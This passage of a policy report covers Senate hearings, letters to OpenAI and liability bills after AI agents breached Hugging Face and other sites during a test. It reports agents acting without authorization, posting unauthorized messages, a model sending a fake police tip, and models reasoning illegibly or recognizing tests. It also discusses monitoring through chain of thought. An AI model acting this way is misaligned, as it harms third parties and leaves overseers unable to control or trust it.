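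The limits mattered soon afterwards, when other researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* reports that the agents used more than ten other websites for unauthorized messages.

Other companies had this problem too. After Anthropic's disclosure in July, Meta also reported a breach by its own agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that the incidents AI companies had disclosed by the end of September included intrusions into government websites. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had twice taken unauthorized actions involving real outside accounts and services. Because several organizations encountered similar behavior independently,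 it would be hard to blame the Hugging Face breach on one badly run test.

### Letters to OpenAI

Members of Congress reacted within days. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had brought up automated AI research in 2025, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed letting the government shut down dangerous American models (Henrys, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*). Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, cited the breach at a Commerce Committee hearing in late July to argue for federal testing of frontier models (EIN Presswire, *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*).

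On August 10, Casar and 28 other House Democrats sent OpenAI's Sam Altman 23 questions and asked him to release the logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Most of the questions concern who knew what and when, but the members asked whether OpenAI would keep pursuing AI that could recursively improve itself before it had guardrails to prevent a repeat. They also asked which internal systems would, if compromised, let a model influence the training or safety testing of a later one. That question connects the breach to recursive self-improvement, because an agent that can tamper with the record of its own test might also be able to tamper with its successor's training.

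OpenAI answered on August 31, a week late, and referred the members to material it had already published. Casar called the response insufficient. OpenAI had not said how often its models had reached the internet without permission, what had happened to the data they took, or whether it had told any government agency. It had also ignored the question about self-improving AI. Casar set a new deadline of September 15, but House Democrats were in the minority and could not compel an answer.

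Hawley was better placed because he chairs the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management. On September 9 he opened an investigation of OpenAI with a letter in which he asked 16 questions and demanded documents, all due by October 1. The Next Web argues that this made the pressure bipartisan, since it had previously come from Democrats and state attorneys general. It also points out that the letter was not a subpoena, so OpenAI could decide how much to hand over.

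Hawley wrote that OpenAI had been "reckless" to continue testing after it noticed rogue behavior. In law, recklessness means more than carelessness. OpenAI says its staff saw the warning signs but did not understand them, which sounds more like negligence. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* reports that Hawley asked for internal communications and decision-making records. These may have been the most valuable part of his request, because messages between managers could help show which description is right.

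Axios reported that Hawley's letter to Altman also cited three Anthropic researchers who had just put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hawley used this estimate to justify investigating an incident in which nobody was hurt.

In a separate letter the same day, Blumenthal (2026) asked Altman seven questions, with answers due September 24. He focused more than Hawley on the quality of the outside investigation, asking whether OpenAI had refused any requests for information from METR and Redwood. He also asked how the company had missed thousands of messages on public websites, and why it had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3 after acknowledging that the model was harder to monitor. Researchers had warned that technical changes in Astra could make it harder to repeat the Hugging Face investigation. That investigation had relied on the agents'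 chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons about its task, to work out why they joined the attack.

It is unclear whether OpenAI answered either senator. In response to Hawley's letter, a spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Also on September 9, OpenAI publicly asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). One of its proposals would require written notice whenever a model got around security controls. The request may have been sincere, but supporting a reporting rule for future incidents is much easier for a company than handing over its records of the last one.

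### The five witnesses

Hawley held his hearing one day before the deadline he had given OpenAI for answers, so senators could not count on having them. *Rogue AI* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs, 2026) contains the hearing record. Altman declined to attend. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday, five days earlier, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but private meetings leave no public record and nobody in them is under oath. None of the five witnesses worked for an AI developer, whereas Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had been star witnesses in 2023. As a result, senators got a clearer account of the danger, but nobody was there to explain or defend OpenAI's decisions.

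Painter mainly asked for more public information. In his written testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. He told senators that agents can now complete tasks that take human experts days. They also work so fast and in such numbers that people often can't supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Painter wanted companies and the government to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work, and incidents of unwanted behavior.

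Several senators liked the idea, which is useful whatever one thinks about superintelligence. How useful depends largely on what companies would have to report. In May, OpenAI's staff saw that an agent was on the internet without permission but didn't realize that it mattered. They might therefore not have reported it under a rule covering "serious" incidents, but they probably would have under a rule covering every unauthorized connection.

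Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies what he calls scheming, when a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing goals of its own. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* lists four requests he made. He wanted developers to be required to give qualified outsiders the same access as employees throughout a model's development, to monitor and control their models, and to keep the models' reasoning readable by humans. He also wanted AI training to become more like an engineering science, with predictable results. Apollo offers a monitoring tool, so it could gain business from these rules. However, employee-level access would address the main weakness of the Hugging Face inquiry, in which outsiders arrived after the damage and saw only part of the records.

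Keeping a model's reasoning readable may be harder. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. The previous year, researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English that they did not fully understand. He said there was no reliable fix, and that training a second model to translate the reasoning would be brittle. A law requiring readable reasoning might therefore prohibit some ways of building a model, which companies would resist if those methods worked better.

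Hobbhahn also thought AI companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic to support his claim that capabilities are advancing faster than safety research. Asked to speed up the code that trains a small model, Claude made it 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. Claude was also leading 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are good evidence that the weak form of self-improvement is accelerating, but weaker evidence about when the strong form will arrive, because the remaining research may be harder to automate.

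Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought state negligence and product liability law, along with the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices, already gave victims and regulators some legal options after an AI agent does damage. But he expected years of confusing case law, and thought criminal statutes requiring intent would sometimes fail. He asked Congress to let people use the federal hacking law to sue AI developers and the companies that deploy agents when an agent commits a cyberattack. His proposal would make the most difference if it covered attacks that no person intended.

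He also proposed strict liability when an agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Victims most need compensation for these harms, and limiting strict liability to them would avoid making developers pay for every chatbot mistake. But the breach that prompted the hearing injured no one, and a website for AI developers may not count as critical infrastructure, so Hugging Face might have to rely on the hacking law or prove negligence.

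Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, described a more familiar danger, an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which AI helped a human intruder look for a way into the equipment that runs the plant. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said AI was not necessarily inventing new attacks on such systems but was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry". Many small American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their own networks. He asked Congress to modernize the law on sharing information about threats and to give operators a clear federal contact during an attack. These measures would help against both criminals and runaway agents, and Congress could adopt them without deciding who is right about self-improving AI. But they would leave utilities and other potential victims to prevent the damage,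 and would require nothing of AI companies.

Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, had resigned from OpenAI partly because he lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. In his spoken statement, he treated the breach as a preview (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He said Anthropic and OpenAI planned to reach superintelligence by automating AI research, and put the chance that they would automate it by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He said they would then have swarms hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and people would be like a company's board of directors, relying on AI-written explanations of work they could no longer follow.

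He asked Congress for much more transparency, including disclosure of incident logs to outsiders. He compared METR's position to being invited to Jurassic Park to investigate one death but forbidden to ask about the other dinosaurs that had escaped. He also asked Congress to make companies use a smaller share of their computing power for AI research and development. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half, and suggested 10% as an example. The rest could go to customers and safety research.

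The breach may show less than Kokotajlo thinks, because OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards. The company later reported that those safeguards make its models more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Kokotajlo had anticipated this objection, arguing that the agents had apparently undergone some safety training and scored reasonably well on safety tests, yet still did things they knew were outside their task. He is right that good scores are weak reassurance, especially as models get better at recognizing tests. But his proposed limit on computing power would be difficult to enforce. Training a model to write better code both serves customers and speeds up AI research, and a company would have a strong incentive to classify the training as customer work.

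### What senators made of it

Hawley treated the breach as a case of a company making a bad product. He said he did not know whether AI might wipe out humanity, but argued that companies should answer for the damage either way. MeriTalk quotes him as tired of "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us". In his view, AI executives were warning that their products were out of control while asking for an exemption from antitrust law and a role in writing the rules. A senator who thinks talk of extinction is absurd can still support his argument. But Hawley's own letter three weeks earlier had cited the extinction warnings as a reason to investigate OpenAI.

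He was less clear about what companies should have to pay for. At the hearing he said "if you break it, you pay for it", which describes strict liability. He also compared AI companies to manufacturers of faulty goods, who face product liability. But the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill he was planning with the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, would make developers liable for reckless design. Hugging Face could get different results under each standard. Product liability would fit poorly because OpenAI had sold nothing. Under a recklessness standard, OpenAI could argue that it had failed to understand the warning signs, but that argument would not help it under strict liability.

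Liability also depends on somebody suing. The day before the hearing, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It asked a court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but did not seek damages. OpenAI said the case had no merit.

Two Republicans, Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa, were more worried about China. Scott repeatedly said that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life and that the United States had to stay competitive. Ernst supported stronger safeguards but said China would not pause if America did. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared some of this concern and said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Gallego found it implausible that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet and social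 media, would let rogue agents run loose in its economy. His argument was reasonable, although Beijing could keep agents off its public networks and still let its laboratories develop AI quickly.

The argument about China is strongest against proposals to slow AI research, such as Kokotajlo's. It is much weaker against rules that would make a company pay when its agents break into another American firm, or require it to report the break-in. Developers would have to spend some money and time complying with such rules, but neither Scott nor Ernst is reported to have explained why this would make the United States lose its lead.

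Another Florida Republican, Ashley Moody, raised the risks of AI-powered fraud and harm to children. She also asked the witnesses about transparency and what Congress could do on information sharing and incident reporting. She started with more ordinary harms, but she asked about much the same kind of measure that Painter wanted.

Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, took the breach as a sign that voluntary promises had failed. The day before, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding", and Kim did not want these to become "empty declarations". He also worried that companies might never disclose many of their incidents. When a company writes its own safety policy, interprets it and judges its own compliance, outsiders have little recourse if they disagree. The House Democrats' letter gives an example.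 According to the letter, in February 2026 OpenAI released a model that it rated as a high cybersecurity risk without some of the safeguards its own safety policy prescribed. The company argued that the model could not act independently for long periods, but admitted that it had no robust way to measure this ability.

Blumenthal joked that companies could stop being morally bound. He wanted Congress to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, his bill with Hawley, which would have the Energy Department test advanced models before release. Government testing might well find dangers that a company misses or plays down, but a rule that applied only at release would have come too late for the Hugging Face breach, or might never have covered the model at all. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI said it never intended to release the main model involved. To prevent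 a similar incident, the government would also need to regulate how companies contain and monitor models during development.

The subcommittee ended its hearing without agreeing on what to do next. A few days later, the New York City Council had more success getting companies to appear. Senior representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta testified there under oath, according to RTTNews' *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026). The council had also subpoenaed SpaceXAI, which did not show up.

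## Bills to make AI developers pay for harm

On October 1, the day after the Senate hearing, Hawley and Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Six days later Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, released a stricter draft called the CLAIM Act. Congress already had two proposals to treat AI as a product: the AI LEAD Act of 2025 and part of a long draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, has proposed instead to protect some developers from lawsuits if they publish enough about their models. None of the five proposals had become law by December 2026, a month before pending bills expire.

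### Extending the hacking law to agents

Hawley and Murphy would expand the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which focuses on intentional break-ins, to cover developers and operators of AI agents. According to MeriTalk, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Developers could face criminal charges as well as civil suits. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop a developer or an operator.

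The test for holding a developer liable is easier to meet than Hawley's speeches suggest. He has talked about reckless design, but "reasonable safeguards" and "had reason to know" describe negligence. OpenAI's explanation that its staff didn't understand the warning signs would therefore be a poor defense. A developer also couldn't protect itself by not looking for dangers, because a court could still consider what the developer should have known. This partly addresses Ramakrishnan's worry that liability makes companies afraid to look.

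The operator test is less clear. Software has no state of mind for a court to examine, so a judge would probably ask whether the operator, rather than the agent, was reckless. This matches the version Hawley described in a newspaper article, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, in which users would be liable when they deploy agents recklessly. Under that reading, a shop that bought an agent to do its bookkeeping would not be liable unless it had ignored clear warnings. OpenAI was both developer and operator in July, so either test could have applied to it.

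Both companies and individuals could probably sue. The existing hacking law lets anyone with at least $5,000 in losses sue, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), and a few days of investigation can cost a victim that much. The bill would cover only hacking, though. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model sent a fake tip to the police. If it used a public form, it probably didn't hack anything, even if the tip wasted detectives' time.

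The criminal provisions may be the hardest to pass as they stand. Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly or face prison. But most ordinary crimes require knowledge, and prison is a severe punishment for missing a danger one merely had reason to know about. Hawley's article described a narrower rule that would let prosecutors charge companies that know their agents are capable of crimes and fail to build safeguards. Congress could limit the criminal provisions to actual knowledge and keep the looser "reason to know" test for civil suits without losing much.

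### Paying without fault

Trahan's bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). One such third party is the freight firm whose server an agent wrecked. Developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

This is strict liability. Plaintiffs would no longer have to hire experts to explain what a careful developer would have done, or obtain internal records to show that the defendant did less, which is the most expensive part of many lawsuits.

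Trahan's proposal goes well beyond the limited strict liability that Ohm requested at the hearing. Ohm's version would probably have done nothing for Hugging Face. Trahan's might help, but it would also expose developers to many more claims, including for mistakes that no precaution would have prevented. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes the bill as draft legislation that Trahan has yet to introduce formally.

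### Treating AI as a product

The AI LEAD Act came out of a different problem, harm to children from chatbots. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat, previewed the bill at a hearing where three parents testified about such harm to their own children. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley, his cosponsor, pointed out that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car and asked why AI should be different. The comparison fits a chatbot that a teenager uses at home better than it fits an agent that escapes from a laboratory.

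The bill's text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), gives victims four ways to hold a developer liable. They can prove that the developer designed the system carelessly, failed to warn of a danger it should have foreseen, or broke a specific promise about the product. They can also prove that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it, in which case the developer is strictly liable, even if it took "all possible care".

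A victim who alleges careless design normally has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. For a shopping agent, the alternative might be to ask its owner before logging in to an unfamiliar site. The victim doesn't have to show this if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Judges and juries could also infer a defect from the accident itself if defects ordinarily cause accidents of that kind and nothing else fully explains this one. This would help outsiders, who rarely know how a model works.

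Other parts of the bill are generous to victims too. Harm includes purely financial losses, for which negligence law usually gives no remedy, as well as emotional distress. Victims have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. Following a safety regulation helps a developer's defense but doesn't rule out liability. States can keep stronger protections. The law would also apply to harm that happened before its enactment, so in theory people could use it to sue over the July breach.

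Hugging Face itself probably couldn't sue under the bill, because the section that creates the right to sue lists the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, but not companies. The drafters may not have intended this, since the bill's findings mention harm to businesses and its definition of a claimant includes them. A court might read the list to include companies, but a company with millions of dollars at stake would not want to rely on that.

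The words "at the time of sale or distribution" are a bigger obstacle. OpenAI never sold the main model behind the breach, so it could argue that there was no moment at which to judge the product defective. A claimant might reply that the bill counts testing as part of design and that OpenAI tested carelessly, but could easily lose because the bill also ties the proof of a better design to the time of sale. The wording causes trouble for products on the market too. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful after taking in new data, so it is hard to say what the product was when the defect appeared.

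Small firms have reason to complain about the bill's definition of AI, which covers any software that uses algorithms or statistics to help make predictions, recommendations or decisions. The bill sets no minimum size, so two people selling a scheduling app would face the same rules as OpenAI. Small toymakers already face product liability, as the sponsors could fairly reply, but few of them have to worry about claims for financial loss from anyone who relied on their toys. A threshold based on revenue or computing power would fix most of this problem while still covering OpenAI.

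The bill would give more protection to businesses that only use AI. A deployer, the bill's term for a person or company that uses or operates a system, would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to release the deployer from the case as long as the developer is part of the case and able to pay. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, victims could collect from the deployer instead.

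Axios asked who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model, which anyone can download and alter, and the agent harms another company. Under the AI LEAD Act, a change counts as a substantial modification only if the original developer neither authorized it nor could reasonably have anticipated it. Open models usually come with permission to modify them, so their developers could stay liable for what strangers build. If the developer is a Chinese company that ignores American courts, the American business pays. The bill requires foreign developers to appoint an American representative to receive lawsuits, but it would be hard to keep files that are already online out of the country.

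The American Institute of Physics' *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* (2025) lists four cosponsors for the bill, from both parties, and no action after its introduction on September 29, 2025.

Senator Marsha Blackburn borrowed most of it for her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages released in March 2026, which would let people sue developers on the same four grounds. *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, a summary from her office, says that "private actors" could sue alongside the attorneys general, which sounds broad enough to include companies. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) says the draft covers financial losses and makes developers and deployers share liability when both contributed to the harm. A separate title creates a duty of care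 toward users, which would not protect a stranger whose server an agent attacks.

The liability title is harder to judge because Blackburn combined it with 16 others, on subjects from copyright to data centers, including a version of the Energy Department testing program that Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) argues that the draft would undermine American technological leadership, citing its copyright rules and the study of nationalization it calls for. A senator who liked the liability rules could vote against the whole package for either reason. In late March Blackburn had not yet formally introduced the draft, and in April the foundation still described it as a discussion draft.

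### Protection in exchange for disclosure

Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. If a doctor uses an AI system to read scans and it misses a tumor, the patient can sue the doctor for malpractice and might also sue the developer. Under the RISE Act, the developer would be immune if it had met the bill's disclosure conditions, and only the doctor would have to pay.

The U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025) sets conditions for protecting AI developers from liability. Before deployment, a developer must publish a model card, which describes the system's training data, test results, limitations and safeguards. It must also publish a model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the system's behavior, and tell professionals about known failures. It can withhold trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and must explain each omission in writing. After discovering a serious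 new way the product can fail, the developer has 30 days to update the documents. If it misses the deadline and someone is harmed as a result, it loses its protection.

Lummis's bill would give AI developers immunity only for errors that occur when a "learned professional" uses AI to serve a client, and never for recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing. PYMNTS contrasts the bill with the ban on state AI regulation that Congress was considering at the time, which would have covered AI's design and performance as well as liability. The bill would override state law only on lawsuits over professional use, and only for developers that had met its conditions.

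In this trade, developers would have to tell doctors and lawyers much more about what goes wrong, which the other bills don't require. But publishing a flaw is much cheaper than fixing it. A company could announce that its scanner misses one small tumor in ten, keep selling it, and leave doctors to find the tumors it missed. Competition might push the company to improve, and a reckless developer would still be liable, but a merely careless one would have less reason to fix its product than it has now.

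The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It was supposed to take effect on December 1, 2025, but Congress had not enacted it by then.

### One breach under the five proposals

Dollar amounts make the differences easier to see. Suppose an agent breaks into the freight firm's server and destroys it. The firm spends $400,000 replacing the machine and its data and $600,000 on investigators, and loses $1 million in business while it is closed. A thousand self-employed customers lose $500 each because their deliveries disappear. The losses total $2.5 million, and the firm bears $2 million of that. Nobody intended the attack, but the developer had seen the same agent break into a computer two months earlier and had left the agent connected to the internet.

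In one version of the story, the agent escapes from the developer's own test. In the other, a retailer has bought the agent and uses it to compare shipping prices.

| | The developer was testing the agent | A retailer was running the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Current negligence law | The developer probably owes the firm $2 million if the firm proves carelessness. The customers probably get nothing. | Whoever was careless owes the firm $2 million. |
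| AI Agent Accountability Act | The developer owes the firm $2 million if its safeguards were unreasonable, which looks likely. | The developer owes the same. The retailer pays only if it was reckless. |
| CLAIM Act | The developer owes at least $2 million, careful or not. | The developer still pays. |
| AI LEAD Act | The customers can claim $500,000, but may lose because nobody sold the agent. The firm must use state law. | The developer owes the customers $500,000 if the agent was defective. The retailer pays if the developer can't. |
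| Blackburn's draft | The firm and customers can probably claim the full $2.5 million, with the same doubt about a product nobody sold. | The developer owes $2.5 million if the agent was defective. |
| RISE Act | No change from current law. | No change, unless the user is a licensed professional serving a client. |

The $500,000 in customer losses is the least certain part of the table. The Hawley and Murphy bill builds on a law concerned mainly with the cost of the break-in itself, so it may not cover a missing parcel. Trahan's bill would help the customers only if its final wording covers this kind of financial loss. Few people would sue over $500 on their own, so the customers' claims depend on a class action or a state attorney general.

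The retailer's contract could also matter more than any statute. One of the largest AI providers has updated its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright. The freight firm never agreed to such a clause, so it could still sue the developer, but the clause could stop the retailer from recovering its own losses from the developer. Under the AI LEAD Act, clauses that unreasonably limit a developer's liability would be unenforceable, and Blackburn's draft would do much the same.

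### Whether existing law is enough

The Trump administration supports liability lawsuits but not these bills. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that creators "are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc reports that Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules. But existing law generally holds creators liable only when someone can prove carelessness or a defect in something they sold. Taken literally, Bessent's statement describes Trahan's bill better than it describes existing law.

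Courts can already do a good deal about harm from AI under existing law, and people are bringing cases. *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (Barnes & Thornburg, February 2026) describes a woman's suit against Elon Musk's xAI over sexually explicit images that its chatbot made from her photographs. She claimed strict liability for defective design, failure to warn and negligence, without relying on a new statute. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a wrong answer from its website chatbot, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was effectively a separate entity. The law firm Dickinson Wright takes cases like this to mean that a company that uses a tool is responsible for what the tool does.

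Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favors strict liability for frontier AI, is less confident. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports his warning that current law might leave nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Both views can be right because they concern different cases. Air Canada had put the chatbot in front of its own customers, so it was easy to say who owed them an accurate answer. Weil is thinking of an agent that attacks a stranger when nobody intended it and the stranger can't show that anybody was careless. Calling the agent a tool doesn't settle who is responsible in that case.

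Courts also can't easily extend to AI the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that an employer is liable under that rule only when the employee has committed a tort, which strictly speaking an AI system can't do because it currently has no legal duties. The article proposes giving AI systems duties of their own, so that courts could reason about what they did without pretending they were people. Making the developer directly liable, as all the bills except Lummis's do, would be simpler for the freight firm.

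The Progressive Policy Institute (2025) objects to letting private parties sue. It argues that fraudulent or deceptive uses of AI are already illegal, that state officials have the tools to act, and that private suits let for-profit lawyers enforce the law as vigilantes. It was criticizing state bills, but the AI LEAD Act would also allow private suits. The objection makes sense when a law punishes technical violations that hurt nobody, because lawyers can then look for missing labels and demand settlements, but it is much weaker when the plaintiff must prove an actual loss. Such a plaintiff may also need a private suit, since a state attorney general with a small staff is unlikely to recover $2 million for one freight company.

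Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, and asked a court to stop the company from developing new models without safety guardrails that an outside party has approved. If a judge agreed, one state would have imposed a kind of licensing through a consumer protection case. Some companies that oppose new legislation might come to prefer it to licensing by court order.

### Whether the threat of paying would work

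Hawley told the hearing that companies would pay more attention to how they train their agents if they knew they would be liable for what the agents did. The usual way to test such a claim is a formula from Judge Learned Hand. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank, he wrote that the owner's duty to guard against accidents depends on three things: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). A company is negligent if it skips a precaution when

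B < P × L

Suppose a major breach would cost victims $200 million, and a developer could cut the yearly chance of one from 5% to 1% by spending $5 million a year to isolate its test agents from the internet and have staff read their logs. These precautions would prevent an average of $8 million in losses a year (0.04 × $200 million). That is more than they cost, so a careful company would pay for them.

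Negligence and strict liability both give the developer a reason to take a $5 million precaution against breaches. If it skips the precaution, it can expect to pay victims an average of $10 million a year under either rule. If it takes the precaution, it owes victims nothing under negligence because it has been careful, so it spends only the $5 million. Under strict liability, it also pays for the breaches that still happen, which average $2 million a year, bringing the total to $7 million, still less than $10 million.

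The main difference between Trahan's bill and Hawley and Murphy's is who bears the remaining $2 million. Victims bear it under negligence, and the developer bears it under strict liability. Strict liability therefore gives the developer a reason to look for safeguards that no judge would think to require, or to run fewer dangerous tests. This is a good argument for strict liability when judges know little about the technology, as is the case with AI. However, a developer that spent sensibly on safety could still have to pay millions because of bad luck.

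The result depends heavily on which loss goes into the formula. If a court counted only the freight firm's breach, the precaution would save an average of $100,000 a year (0.04 × $2.5 million), and the developer's lawyers would argue that spending $5 million on it would be absurd. The firm's lawyers would answer that a developer releasing thousands of agents should consider everyone those agents might affect. The firm would have the better argument, because negligence concerns the harm a company could have foreseen, not just the harm one plaintiff suffered.

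These bills assume that victims find out who harmed them. In May 2026, an attack forced RubyGems, a registry of software packages, to temporarily stop accepting new users. Independent researchers later linked the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, partly because some of the packages involved had "oai" in their names. OpenAI said it was investigating. Other victims may never get such a clue, and the best evidence is usually in the developer's own logs.

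If only one victim in four can identify the developer and win, a developer that skips a $5 million precaution expects to pay $2.5 million a year in damages instead of $10 million, so skipping it is cheaper. Neither strict liability nor the AI LEAD Act's generous deadline for suing solves this, because the victim still has to know whose agent caused the harm. The law could close this gap with punitive damages, which a court awards on top of the victim's actual loss. A developer that pays in one case out of four should pay four times the loss in total each time, which would bring its expected cost back to $10 million.

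Punitive damages can only partly make up for the victims who never win in court. Courts usually reserve them for reckless or malicious conduct, and the Supreme Court held in 2003 that they should rarely exceed nine times the actual loss. If only one victim in twenty wins, punitive damages would have to be nineteen times that victim's loss to cover the harm to all twenty. It would make more sense to help more victims find out that AI harmed them. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and fix any harm. A binding reporting rule would make all these liability bills more effective.

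The formula also assumes that the developer knows roughly how likely a breach is. OpenAI resumed its tests in July after failing to understand the significance of what its staff had seen in May. A company that thinks a risk is near zero won't spend much to avoid it, however large the penalty. Strict liability would at least give the company a reason to find out how likely a breach is.

### Losses larger than the company

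A bigger problem appears when the possible loss exceeds everything the developer owns. Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets does research that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, perhaps by crippling power grids and banks. The average loss is $1 billion a year, so if the company could remove the danger for $200 million a year, it clearly should.

But the company can't lose more than $50 billion, so its expected payment is only $50 million a year (0.001 × $50 billion). A company that cared only about money would not spend $200 million to avoid that. This is true under either negligence or strict liability, and it would still be true if the damage were $10 trillion, because the company would be just as bankrupt. Hawley said that under his bill companies would have "every incentive" to keep their products safe, but that is wrong for harms this large. Most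 executives do have reasons besides money to prevent such harm, including not wanting to cripple the power grid, but those reasons don't come from liability.

The AI LEAD Act would make deployers pay when the developer can't, which would add some money to compensate victims. It could also make large customers wary of developers with thin finances. But a small deployer, such as a dentist who uses an AI receptionist, has no way to judge whether the developer might cause a catastrophe. Small deployers also have so little money that victims would recover little even if thousands of them went bankrupt.

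Compulsory insurance is more promising. Suppose the law required the developer to buy $300 billion of coverage. An insurer would charge at least $300 million a year, its average expected payout, and much less if the developer removed the danger. Spending $200 million to do so would then save the developer $300 million. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect the company before anything went wrong, whereas a lawsuit comes only after the harm. Since 1957, Congress has required nuclear plants to carry insurance and has capped their liability.

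Insurers offer far less than $300 billion of cover for any single risk, and they would have to guess what to charge for it. They set house fire premiums using records of millions of past fires, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. An insurer that underestimated the danger would sell a reckless company a cheap policy and make it look responsible. Smaller mandatory policies, in the low billions, are more realistic and would at least ensure that victims like Hugging Face were compensated. The AI LEAD Act doesn't require insurance, which is surprising because the bill plans for developers going bankrupt.

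Weil has suggested that when an agent causes a small harm that could have been a vast one, courts should charge the developer punitive damages for the larger risk, while it can still pay. If one trillion-dollar catastrophe is expected for every thousand breaches like the freight firm's, the developer would owe, for each breach, a thousandth of the $950 billion it could never pay after a catastrophe. That comes to $950 million, on top of $2.5 million in actual losses.

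This approach would give the company a reason to prevent catastrophes. But $950 million is 380 times the actual loss, and courts would probably limit the award to about $22.5 million under the Supreme Court's guideline. A jury would also have to decide the ratio of freight breaches to catastrophes, on which experts differ enormously. Congress might avoid the limit on awards by creating a civil penalty payable to the government, but someone would still have to choose the ratio.

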